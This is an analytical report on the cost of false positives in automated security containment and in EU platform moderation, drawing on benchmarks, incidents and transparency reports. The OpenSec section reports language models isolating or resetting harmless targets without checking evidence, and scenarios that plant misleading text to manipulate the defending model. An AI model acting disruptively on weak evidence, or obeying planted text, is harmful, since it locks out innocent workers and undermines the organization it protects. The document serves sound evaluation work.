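*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) estimates the cost of wrongly declining a card payment. It assumes that half of the customers won't use the card for that purchase after all, and that the bank then loses a fee of 1.75%. A wrongly declined payment of €100 therefore costs about 88 cents on average. The paper acknowledges that merchants have other costs and that banks may lose customers, but its calculation sets both at zero. The result covers only the bank's lost fees, so it is the wrong measure of the harm to the shop and the customer.

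Brynjolfsson and his co-authors defend their own rough figures by arguing that "it is better to be approximately correct than precisely wrong". They were writing about GDP, which largely leaves out free services. Their argument supports estimating costs that would otherwise be omitted, but it doesn't justify publishing a single number. If the firm's employees lose only half of each hour without access, and an hour is worth $40, the cost is about $90,000. If they lose the whole hour and it is worth $100, the cost is $424,000. The firm should publish that range, along with the number of errors and the hours without access, so that readers can apply their own price.

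The range is often narrow enough to settle the question. Suppose that having an analyst approve every server isolation would prevent all five server errors and cost $20,000 a year in staff time. Those errors cost about $60,000 even on the lowest assumptions, so the firm can require approval without deciding what an hour is worth, provided the wait wouldn't give a real intruder much of an advantage.

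## Wrongly locked accounts and isolated machines in security operations

### From alert to containment

How much an intruder gains from a delay depends on the steps between the first sign of trouble and the response. In a security operations center (SOC), a security information and event management (SIEM) program gathers logs of activity on computers, servers and network equipment. It compares them with rules and a picture of normal activity, and raises an alert when something doesn't fit. An analyst then triages the alert by checking whether it is real and how urgent it is. If it looks like an attack, the SOC contains it, for example by locking the account or isolating the computer, and investigates further afterwards.

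The first software to take over containment followed fixed instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), official guidance written with partners abroad, describes SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) programs, which carry out a written "playbook" when a particular event occurs. A playbook might quarantine a computer, block some network traffic or cancel a user's login details. It doesn't require AI, and it runs even if the alert is wrong.

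Newer products also judge whether there is an attack. Microsoft Defender combines alerts from different sources and isolates a computer if it is confident enough that together they indicate an attack. Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where a user had opened a malicious file. Two detectors raised alerts in the same second. The software took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the computer and another 26 to do it, and QNET's analysts didn't have to do anything. The average alert in Kohgadai's survey waited longer than that for an analyst.

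An isolated computer can reach only Microsoft's security services and anything the customer has exempted. The isolation ends automatically after a time, and analysts can end it sooner. Microsoft has so far limited the feature to workstations, so it doesn't cut off the shared servers whose loss would affect the most people.

Security teams are also starting to use language models for this work. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already deployed a model to handle alerts about "impossible travellers", whose accounts log in from distant places within an implausibly short time. Most interviewees wanted a model to assist them with triage, not to do it for them. Among Kohgadai's respondents, however,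 43% let AI carry out at least low-risk actions by itself.

Analysts disagreed about letting a model contain threats. One considered it too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous and said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. That is true of many accounts, but a lock that lasted an eight-hour working day would cost the invented firm $510, more than three times as much as its usual two-hour lock.

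### From wasted time to wrongful containment

Earlier research on false positives in SOCs focused mostly on analysts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* (2022) drew on interviews with 21 practitioners, and later researchers cite it as evidence that false alarms exhaust analysts and cause them to overlook real attacks. The study was qualitative, so the figure in its title is not a measured rate. However, Thurner and colleagues mention an earlier study, by Kokulu and others, in which practitioners didn't consider false positives a primary issue.

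One of the managers whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule. Each false alert takes an analyst a few minutes to review. If the model had been able to isolate the computers involved, it could have stopped the backups every night, and the company might not have noticed until it needed to restore lost data.

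### OpenSec: a test of restraint

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measures how often AI models act against the wrong target when they can contain an attack. Each simulated incident starts with a phishing email that steals someone's login details. The attacker then uses them, moves to other computers, opens data and tries to send it out. The model defending the network has 15 steps in which it can search logs and read emails and alerts, or act by isolating a computer, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. Barnes scored containment on what the models did, regardless of what they wrote in their final reports.

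In January 2026 Barnes reported results for four models, with 40 incidents each.

| Model | Incidents in which it took any containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Average step of first action | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 (100%) | 33 (82.5%) | 4.1 | 38% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 (92.5%) | 26 (65%) | 9.0 | 54% |
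| Gemini 3 | 30 (75%) | 23 (57.5%) | 8.6 | 43% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 25 (62.5%) | 18 (45%) | 10.6 | 39% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat. But they also acted against harmless computers, domains or users, usually without first looking up trusted evidence about them.

The 82.5% that Barnes calls a false positive rate is the share of incidents in which the model took at least one wrong action, not the share of innocent targets it acted against or the share of its actions that were wrong. An incident where the model isolates the right computer and one wrong one counts the same as an incident where it isolates ten wrong ones. Barnes also reports that all four models took between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong actions for each correct one. This implies a precision of about 70%, with hardly any difference between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5.

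Sonnet's lower figure comes largely from the 15 incidents in which it took no containment action. It made at least one mistake in 18 of the 25 incidents where it did act, or 72%. Every incident was a real attack, so the attacker carried on unhindered in the other 15. Barnes's scoring gives a point for each correct containment and takes off half a point for each wrong one, up to a limit. Barnes deliberately left out a penalty for failing to contain, intending to add one once models could choose the right targets. Until then, a low rate of wrong actions could mean that a model is careful or only that it rarely acts.

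The number of test scenarios is also unclear. Barnes lists 20 scenarios of standard difficulty but then describes the evaluation as using 40. If each model went through the same 20 twice, the results are weaker evidence than 40 separate incidents would be. Even with 40 separate incidents, the true rate could be from about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2 and from about 31% to 60% for Sonnet.

Other features of the test could have raised the number of wrong actions. The instructions listed every containment tool and gave usage examples, which may have encouraged the models to use the tools. Attackers may also try to provoke automated defences into harming the organization they protect, and Barnes's scenarios include planted text meant to mislead the model. Even the most effective kind of planted text worked in only 15% to 25% of incidents, so it probably doesn't explain most of the mistakes.

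Every incident in the test includes an attack, so the test can't show how the models would behave on an ordinary day, when nearly every alert is harmless. Barnes also didn't test human analysts for comparison. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, so these figures from the start of 2026 may not apply to what companies are buying now.

### Canale's simulation: faster but fewer

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares automatic containment with human review in a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The simulated company has 200 people and 343 devices, and its logs contain 26 types of attack along with harmless activity that resembles them. In a two-day run with 73 attacks, a language model read each alert and gave a verdict and a confidence level.

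Canale compared a policy in which a person reviews every alert with one in which software acts on the model's classifications. Under the automatic policy, the software immediately isolates the target if the model classifies the alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closes alerts the model classifies as harmless and passes the rest to a person.

| | A person reviews every alert | Software acts on the model's verdicts |
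|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by a person each day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions each day | none | 16 |
| Wrongful automatic actions each day | none | 2 |

The software cut the median response time by more than two-thirds and the number of reviews by more than nine-tenths, but it contained only about half as many attacks. Canale attributes losses of this kind to the model closing alerts about real attacks. An organization that reported only response time and analysts' workload would call this result a great success.

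The two medians also cover different attacks, because each includes only the attacks that were contained. Suppose the 17 attacks the software contained were all among the 32 that the human reviewers contained. If the software's median covered all 32, with the 15 it missed counted as never contained, it would be roughly the time of the software's slowest containment. Canale doesn't give that time, but it must be at least 8.9 minutes and could be much longer.

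About 33 false alarms a day reached the model, and the software acted on two of them. In one example, it isolated an engineer who was dealing with an incident, when losing access would be especially harmful. Two of the software's 16 daily actions were wrongful, a precision of 87.5%. When Canale raised the required confidence to 95%, the software took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful, a precision of about 91%. The stricter rule therefore prevented 0.7 wrongful actions a day, but also about 1.3 correct ones.

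Even the lower precision would be too optimistic for a real company. The simulation has about 49 attacks a day on 200 people, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real network would see. If a company of that size suffered one attack every ten days, the same software would make about 10 correct isolations a year. The harmless look-alikes would remain, so it would also make about 730 wrongful isolations a year, between three and four per employee, and its precision would be about 1%.

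These estimates assume that wrongful actions continue at the same rate and that a company would leave the software unchanged after the first bad week. The comparison is also a little unfair to the software, because Canale counts wrongful actions only for the automatic policies, and people who review 76 alerts a day would surely make some mistakes too.

Canale also tested how well Gemini 4, a much newer model than those in OpenSec, decides which alerts analysts should see. It cut the false alarms that reached them from 33 a day to 3, but it closed every alert about 12 of the 39 attacks the detectors had found. Canale then improved the detectors, sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and let the model close the others only when it was at least 90% confident. In three simulated runs, Gemini 4 hid none of the 25 attacks that analysts would see only if it passed on an alert. In three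 fresh runs, it hid 4 of 23.

Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect little else. The simulation supports this, but the right size for that set depends on how common attacks and harmless activity that resembles them are in a particular network, and no simulation can determine how common they are.

### Software that stopped a company's own program

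Published incidents show what simulations leave out, but they are a poor guide to how often mistakes happen because companies rarely write about ordinary ones. The clearest example of a false positive leading to containment is in *Stories from the SOC*, an undated account by LevelBlue, a company that monitors other organizations' networks.

One evening after working hours, a program started on a customer's server, and the security software, SentinelOne, rated it malicious because it appeared to be trying to evade detection. SentinelOne stopped and quarantined the program because the customer had put the server under a "Protect" policy, which lets the software act without human approval. Under a "Detect" policy, it would only have raised an alert. The program was process-automation software that the customer regarded as critical, and it had been running on that server for months.

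The customer contacted LevelBlue the next morning to ask what had happened. LevelBlue could explain why the software had been able to act but not why its rating of a familiar program had changed, because SentinelOne doesn't disclose how it reaches its ratings. LevelBlue suggested that an update to the program or the detection software might have caused the change.

The program was apparently down from the evening until at least the following morning. LevelBlue doesn't give the exact duration, the number of people affected or the cost. It does say that the alarm was already marked as dealt with when it reached its SOC, and by the usual measures this would count as an excellent result. LevelBlue sells monitoring by human analysts, so it has a reason to show that software needs supervision, but the sequence of events is plausible and quite specific.

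### A weekend of false warnings

On the weekend of 19 and 20 April 2025, Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing logins, locked out users at many organizations. Alerts listed the users' passwords as leaked. Many administrators blamed a new feature that checks for leaked passwords.

Microsoft's support staff gave a different explanation, which Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces in full. Microsoft had been storing some refresh tokens, the digital passes that keep people signed in, in its own logs by mistake. It discovered this on Friday 18 April and cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated the alerts. Microsoft had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. In TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, a spokesperson confirmed that the company had "inadvertently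 generated security alerts" and had fixed the problem.

No detector had misclassified anyone here, and AI doesn't seem to have played any part. The alerts were a side effect of a repair, but the systems that received them had no way to detect this and blocked people as they would have after a real leak.

The length of the lockouts is uncertain. Microsoft dates the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the Office 365 for IT Pros article describes a log entry that records the change to its writer's account at 05:01 on Saturday. A lock could also outlast the alerts, because it ended only when the user reset the password or an administrator marked the user as safe in Entra. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* describes the second option.

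Microsoft has given no public count of the people affected. It referred to "a small percentage of users", but meant those whose tokens it had stored. The other figures come from administrators' Reddit posts, quoted by Wancore, a website that reposted an early news report. One company that manages IT for others wrote that about a third of its own accounts were locked. Another company, which monitors customers' networks, reported more than 20,000 notifications overnight. These figures can't be added up or converted into a number of people, since several notifications may concern the same person.

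The episode also complicates the estimates in earlier sections, which treat each wrongful action as a separate piece of evidence. If one fault locks 300 accounts in a morning, those 300 locks are evidence of only one fault, and a yearly error rate that includes them is a poor guide to the next year. Such an event belongs on its own line in the count, with the number of people affected and the hours they lost.

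### A score that turned visitors into bots

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps them block attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to have come from a person rather than an automated program (a bot). Customers can then write rules that block requests with bad scores.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's bot scoring failed. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file listing the traits that the model examines and pushed it over the limit set by the software on Cloudflare's machines. The newer version of that software returned error pages. The older version let requests through but gave each one a score of zero, so customers who had rules to block bots would have seen "large numbers of false positives".

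The main disruption lasted about three hours, from around 11:20 to 14:30 UTC, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. At first, the system kept recovering and failing again because it produced a new file every five minutes and only some were faulty. Most of the damage, including the error pages that made the news, was an ordinary outage and shouldn't be counted as false positives. Only customers who used the older software and blocked traffic by score wrongly turned visitors away.

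Cloudflare hasn't said how many visitors were affected. It could probably estimate the number, since the affected requests all had the same unusual score. The websites' operators would have found this harder, because they saw only blocked requests.

### Microsoft's case for leaving it on

Microsoft advises customers to keep automatic containment switched on. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Microsoft would not comment on a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, but said that opting out "materially increases risk", especially in attacks that spread across several kinds of system, where a few minutes' delay can allow serious damage. Microsoft recommends that customers adjust the settings for groups of devices and exempt particular users, computers or addresses.

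This is a serious argument, and the QNET case illustrates it. Smaller security teams have the most to gain because they can't watch their alerts all night.

The exemptions help only customers who know beforehand which systems they can't do without. LevelBlue's customer knew that its program was critical but had left the server under the "Protect" policy, perhaps because nothing had gone wrong for months. Exempting a server also gives a real intruder more time on it.

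Enriquez's paper describes harm that can occur even when the software is right. In spring 2025, an employee entered login details on a fraudulent website. Defender detected this and within minutes had disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realize that the software had made these changes. They thought the attacker was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. Because the flag was correct, a count of wrongful actions would not include this incident, even though it took up senior staff's time.

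Microsoft reports that Defender isolates a device only when its verdict meets a threshold "maintained at 99% precision". If that holds for customers' computers, one isolation in 100 is wrongful, a far lower share than in any result from Canale's simulation. A customer with 200 isolations a year could expect two wrongful ones.

Microsoft doesn't say how many isolations the 99% figure covers, over what period, or who decided which ones were correct. It also doesn't say whether 99% is a target that the engineers set in testing or a result from customers' networks, where attacks may be rarer. The average could also hide differences between customers. A company with many attacks might see almost no mistakes, while another, whose administrators use unusual tools, sees most of them. Microsoft leaves the customer's own security team to bring wrongly isolated computers back online.

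### What official guidance asks for

Government agencies accept automated response but want organizations to limit it. The Australian Signals Directorate's 2025 guidance, which the US agency CISA also presents in *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, warns that a badly configured automated response system may mistake normal behaviour for an attack, isolate the user or computer, and disrupt services. It advises most organizations without an experienced security team to put off buying such a system. Those that go ahead should first spend at least several weeks learning what normal activity looks like on their network. They should also involve lawyers or compliance staff, and the developers of in-house software, who know what an automatic response might break.

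The guidance recommends regular testing, including tests that the system stays quiet when nothing is wrong. But everything it lists for testing is a sign of attack, such as unusual network scanning. A team that followed the list would learn whether its software catches intruders, but not whether it locks out the administrator who runs the backups. The guidance doesn't recommend that organizations count wrongful actions either.

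On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it recommends that a person review or approve high-impact actions where mistakes would have serious consequences. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) separately warns that AI systems can create new openings for attackers if they take "automated actions without adequate safeguards".

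Rules for factories, power stations and similar sites are stricter, because isolating the wrong machine there can stop a physical process. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) cites a standard from NIST, the US standards agency, that limits automated containment in industrial control systems to actions the operators have vetted.

Requiring approval before isolating a server suited the invented firm, provided that a short delay did little to help an intruder. The rule is harder to apply when an action is both disruptive and urgent, such as cutting off a server that an attacker seems to be encrypting. The organization then has to estimate the harm of a wrongful isolation and the harm of a late one, and compare them.

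### What nobody has published

No public source gives the figures needed for this comparison. No large supplier of security software seems to have published how many accounts its products locked and how many computers they isolated in a year, how many of those actions were mistakes, how long the mistakes lasted or how many people they affected. The reports on the three incidents explain the causes and give at least rough times, but not the number of people affected. Microsoft promised a fuller review of the Entra lockouts, but only to affected customers.

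Without measurements of the disruption a response causes, designers have to estimate it. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) proposes software that ranks possible responses by how well they would contain the attack, minus a penalty for disrupting the business. Its example sets the disruption at 0.15 for isolating a finance worker's computer and 0.30 for disabling the worker's account, so isolation ranks first. If the value for isolation had been 0.5, disabling the account would have scored slightly higher. The idea is sensible, but the values come from the designers' judgement rather than from observed disruption to workers.

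Suppliers and customers each have part of the evidence. A supplier's records show when its software isolated a computer and when somebody released it. The customer finds out whether there was an attack, but often doesn't record the answer in a form the supplier can use.

The Entra lockouts show how this can distort a count. When an administrator marks a user as safe, Microsoft receives a fairly clear sign of a false positive, and the number of those signs would be a useful minimum for the number of false positives. But one user, who described his lockout in an Office 365 for IT Pros article, suspected that his alert was false and reset his password because that was the easiest way to get back in. Entra accepts a secure password reset as a remedy for the risk it has flagged, so a count based on that record could include him among users whose passwords had really leaked.

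## Wrongly removed posts and suspended accounts in content moderation

### What European law makes platforms publish

Large online platforms in the European Union, unlike suppliers of security software, have to disclose their mistakes. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online services handle illegal and harmful content, requires them to publish how much they remove, how accurate their automated tools are, and how often they reverse decisions after users complain.

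In the EU, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. The user can complain to the platform and also go to an independent dispute body. Platforms with at least 45 million EU users must publish a report every six months.

At first, each company used its own categories and file formats in its reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with a single template. The first reports to use the template covered July to December 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

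In the template, platforms must report how many actions software took with no human involvement, and the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated tools. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the tools catch. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received, how many they rejected, accepted or partly accepted, and their median decision time in hours. Complaints about removed posts, suspended accounts and lost earnings are listed separately.

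This is far more than security suppliers publish, but the template doesn't require platforms to report how many actions were wrongful. The false positive rate is only an optional indicator. Platforms also choose how to measure accuracy, provided they describe the method, so two figures in the same column can come from very different calculations.

### One template, several meanings

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports from eight social media platforms, which included figures for the platforms' automated tools.

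| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's tools can miss almost half of the rule-breaking content and still be 100% accurate, after rounding, because nearly everything on Facebook is harmless and leaving it alone counts as a correct decision. TikTok must have left most such decisions out of its calculation, because its three figures fit together only if it included just one or two harmless items that the tools had left alone for every 100 items that broke the rules. Including them all would also bring TikTok's accuracy close to 100%, so the gap between 91.8% and 100% is no evidence that Facebook's tools are better.

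TikTok's recall figure is odd too. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and the recall column also lists 93.8%. If these are the same figure, it is the percentage of TikTok's handled violations that software dealt with alone. It would then leave out rule-breaking videos that nobody noticed, which recall is meant to account for. YouTube's 0.15%, taken literally, would mean that its tools catch three rule-breaking items in every 2,000.

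The number of actions, which is the denominator of an error rate, is also uncertain. The reports and the public database should give the same number of actions that each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its own rules. For Facebook, the two differ by about 7%. For TikTok, the report gives 259 million actions and the database 169 million. For YouTube's user content, the report gives 30 million and the database 170,000. X reported to the database that people had made practically all of its decisions without any automation and on the same day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

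The database covers actions against accounts, which Meta's own enforcement report mostly leaves out. More than three-quarters of the entries from Facebook and Instagram concern accounts, or at least 175 million entries in six months. Many of these accounts were probably fake. But each entry describes the action when Meta took it, not what happened later, so the entries can't show how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people.

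### TikTok's removals

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. Social Media Today quotes TikTok's claim that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If software made 93.8% of the removals, or about 105 million, an error rate of 2.4% implies 2.5 million wrongful removals, or nearly 14,000 a day.

These figures don't reliably show whether TikTok's moderation is getting better or worse. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives 27.8 million removals and an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of that year. By the second half, removals seem to have quadrupled and the error rate to have tripled. But the second-half total includes comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and TikTok may have calculated the accuracy rate differently from the precision it reported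 later.

A comparison with the following period, the first half of 2026, is safer. TikTok removed about 104 million items in that period, 94.1% of them automatically (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). It had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

TikTok's worldwide figures suggest a higher error rate than its European ones. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos equal 4.8% of removals, twice the 2.4% it reported in Europe, and include only the mistakes somebody caught. But the worldwide figure covers only videos and includes decisions by people, who may get the harder cases.

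### How high precision and frequent reversals can both be true

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed.

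Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate", but comparing it with precision shows why it is a bad measure of error.

| Platform | Precision of automated tools | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 97.6% | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 86.4% (user content) | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

Among these three platforms, the more precise the tools were, the larger the share of complaints that led to a reversal. This is possible because precision is the share of all automated actions that were correct, while the reversal rate covers only contested actions, which are more likely to be mistakes.

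For every 1,000 actions that TikTok took on its own initiative, it received about 60 complaints and reversed 28 decisions. Nearly half of the complaints succeeded, but if all the uncontested actions were correct, TikTok was right more than 97% of the time.

For every 1,000 actions it took, Snapchat received fewer than 7 complaints and reversed fewer than one decision. If 94% precision holds for all its actions, about 60 of every 1,000 were wrongful, and Snapchat reversed only about one in 77 of those. A low reversal rate may mean that a platform makes few mistakes, but it could also mean that wronged users don't complain or that reviewers rarely change a decision.

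TikTok's 28 reversals slightly exceed the 24 errors per 1,000 that its precision implies, which shouldn't happen if both figures describe the same actions. They probably don't, because the precision figure covers only automated decisions, while the complaints may also concern decisions by people and refusals to remove content that users had reported. TikTok may also have reversed some correct decisions as a courtesy.

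The two figures might also be close because they measure nearly the same thing. In its first report under the Act, TikTok (2023) wrote that it considered the outcomes of user appeals the relevant measure of its automated moderation. If it still calculates precision that way, it counts every uncontested removal as correct, and its true precision is at most 97.6%, leaving aside any removals it reversed as a courtesy.

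### What the reversal total leaves out

The 39.1% rate excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. Including those complaints would put the overall rate between 28%, if Google had rejected them all, and 56%, if it had accepted them all.

The total also mixes very different businesses. Google Shopping reversed its decision in 90.3% of complaints, and the clothing retailer SHEIN did so in 93.5%. Many of these complaints come from sellers about product listings. If a seller corrects a listing and the platform restores it, the platform may record a reversal even though the original removal was right. Posts and listings therefore need separate reversal rates. Removals and refusals to remove also need separate rates, because a successful complaint about a refusal corrects a missed violation rather than a wrongful removal.

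The rate depends on how easy and how safe it is to complain. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months, about one for every five complaints it received. The Act allows this, and YouTube has a legitimate interest in discouraging people who contest everything, but the penalty may also deter users with good grounds. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's preliminary view that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the Act. If people find the system hard to use, Meta will receive fewer complaints, and those may come from users with unusually strong cases or from users who are unusually persistent.

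Even a careful reversal is usually the platform's own judgement of whether it correctly applied rules it wrote. According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law.

### An outside opinion

Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that hear disputes under the Act. Its reviewers read the disputed content and decide whether the platform followed its own policies. According to its *Transparency Report*, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its remit.

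The reviewers overturned 52% of removals in the nearly 600 cases where the platform handed over the removed content. The rate was 55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram. It varied more by subject, from 65% for restricted goods and services to zero for misinformation, though there were only 12 misinformation cases.

None of these rates estimates how many removals are wrong overall, because they cover only disputes that users cared enough to pursue, and because platforms didn't supply the content in about two-thirds of the removal cases that the Centre decided. The 52% does show that independent reviewers applying a platform's own rules to contested posts disagree with the platform about half the time. The rules are often hard to apply. In one case, Facebook removed an artistic nude photograph even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's policy required. The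 Centre overturned the removal, and Meta restored the photo.

If a platform doesn't hand over the content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. These defaults made up 72% of its 10,285 decisions. The Centre ruled against the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content, and in 88% of all cases when defaults are included. Maynard finds that 85.5% of all out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against platforms, and concludes that users win almost six times out of seven. That total very probably includes defaults, so many of those users won only because the platform had not sent the content.

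Suspended accounts are the worst-documented part of the record. The Centre has received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions since June 2025, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit. Platforms supplied enough information for it to decide fewer than 150 of these, and it overturned 35% of the suspensions it ruled on. The share of the 5,000 suspensions that were wrongful could therefore be anywhere from about 1%, if platforms were right in every undecided case, to about 98%, if they were wrong in all of them.

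Meta supplied the content at issue in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send the short description on the user's profile instead. Even when platforms cooperate, the Centre asks only for the last item that supposedly broke the rules. A user whose account was suspended after five strikes, four of them mistaken, would lose the dispute if the fifth was correct.

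Winning may not help either, because the decisions aren't binding and platforms often don't disclose whether they have followed them. Decisions took 65 days on average, which can be a long time to wait for a default ruling for somebody who earns a living from the account.

### Errors in the other direction

The Centre also hears from people who reported content that a platform then left up. After reviewing the content, it overturned 63% of these decisions, including 70% of the 1,433 that concerned reported hate speech. For TikTok, it overturned 83% of the hate speech decisions. The overturned decisions are missed cases, which are more common in the Centre's files than wrongful removals.

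The mix of cases partly reflects who files disputes. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three organizations that campaign against hate speech or promote media diversity, and they had good reason to choose clear examples. In another batch, a group submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse after a Champions League football match, and the Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 it had reviewed. By contrast, the Centre agreed with platforms in 69% of cases where they had left up alleged misinformation.

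A platform could reduce wrongful removals by removing fewer posts, but some of the posts it left up would be abusive. Facebook's tools have a recall of 52%, which suggests that they miss almost as much rule-breaking content as they catch. Anyone judging a fall in wrongful removals should therefore also check how the number of missed cases changed over the same period.

### YouTube's copyright disputes

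YouTube has published figures on copyright disputes since 2021, before the Act applied. Its Content ID system compares uploaded videos with files supplied by rights holders. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, take its advertising income or track it.

In the first half of 2021, Content ID produced about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and YouTube reported that uploaders won 60% of the disputes. At least 2.2 million or so claims, 0.3% of the total, were therefore unjustified. As on TikTok, users contested very few actions but succeeded in a high proportion of those cases.

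Uploaders also don't necessarily agree with the claims they leave undisputed. An uploader's dispute goes first to the rights holder who made the claim. An uploader who keeps fighting after a rejection risks a formal removal request and a copyright strike against the channel, so someone who is in the right may decide that a few dollars of advertising income aren't worth the risk. The success rate of disputes is an uncertain measure too, because a claim lapses if the rights holder doesn't answer in time, and some successful disputes may be lapses rather than admitted mistakes.

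### Discord's bug

In July 2026 users of Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, complained that it had banned them for posting pictures of chessboards and game inventories. Discord's safety system also works by matching images to known harmful material. Innocent images can look similar, and a member of staff is meant to review every match before Discord acts. During the review, the system should only pause the user's uploads.

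A bug made Discord's system ban accounts and prevented it from lifting the bans after review, according to a Discord thread quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. According to the thread, the bug affected about 8,200 accounts since May, plus 200 over the previous weekend. Discord's technology chief, quoted by GMX, gave about 8,000 plus 200, so the total is about 8,200 or 8,400.

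Discord expected false positives and had designed a mild response to them, but the bug changed that response from a short pause to the loss of an account for up to two months. The detector itself got no worse, so a team that tracked only the share of correct matches would have seen nothing unusual. A daily count of accounts still banned after a reviewer had cleared them would have been zero until May and above zero every week after that. Discord admitted that it "should have caught this sooner", according to Level Up's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks*, which adds that some users still reported being locked out after Discord announced that it had restored everyone.

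Like the Entra lockouts, the 8,200 bans came from one fault and should be listed separately in any yearly count. Discord published the number of bans, the period and the cause, which is more than Microsoft published about the Entra lockouts. Discord hasn't published how long the typical user was locked out, though it should be able to work this out from its records of bans and restorations.

### Meta's suspended accounts

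Constantin summarizes a July 2026 New York Times report on people who had lost Facebook and Instagram accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband teach English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, telling her that it would permanently delete her information and that she couldn't request another review.

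Athenia Rodney had run JuneteenthNY, a community group, for 17 years when hackers took over her accounts and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Publicity also worked for Noah Dunnagan's Google account after the official route had failed.

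Rodney's case is hard to classify. If the hackers posted such material, the software correctly identified the material but not who posted it. Removing it at once was right, but it was wrong to treat the owner as the offender and give her no way to prove otherwise. Someone in the EU in the same position couldn't take the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, which doesn't accept cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material.

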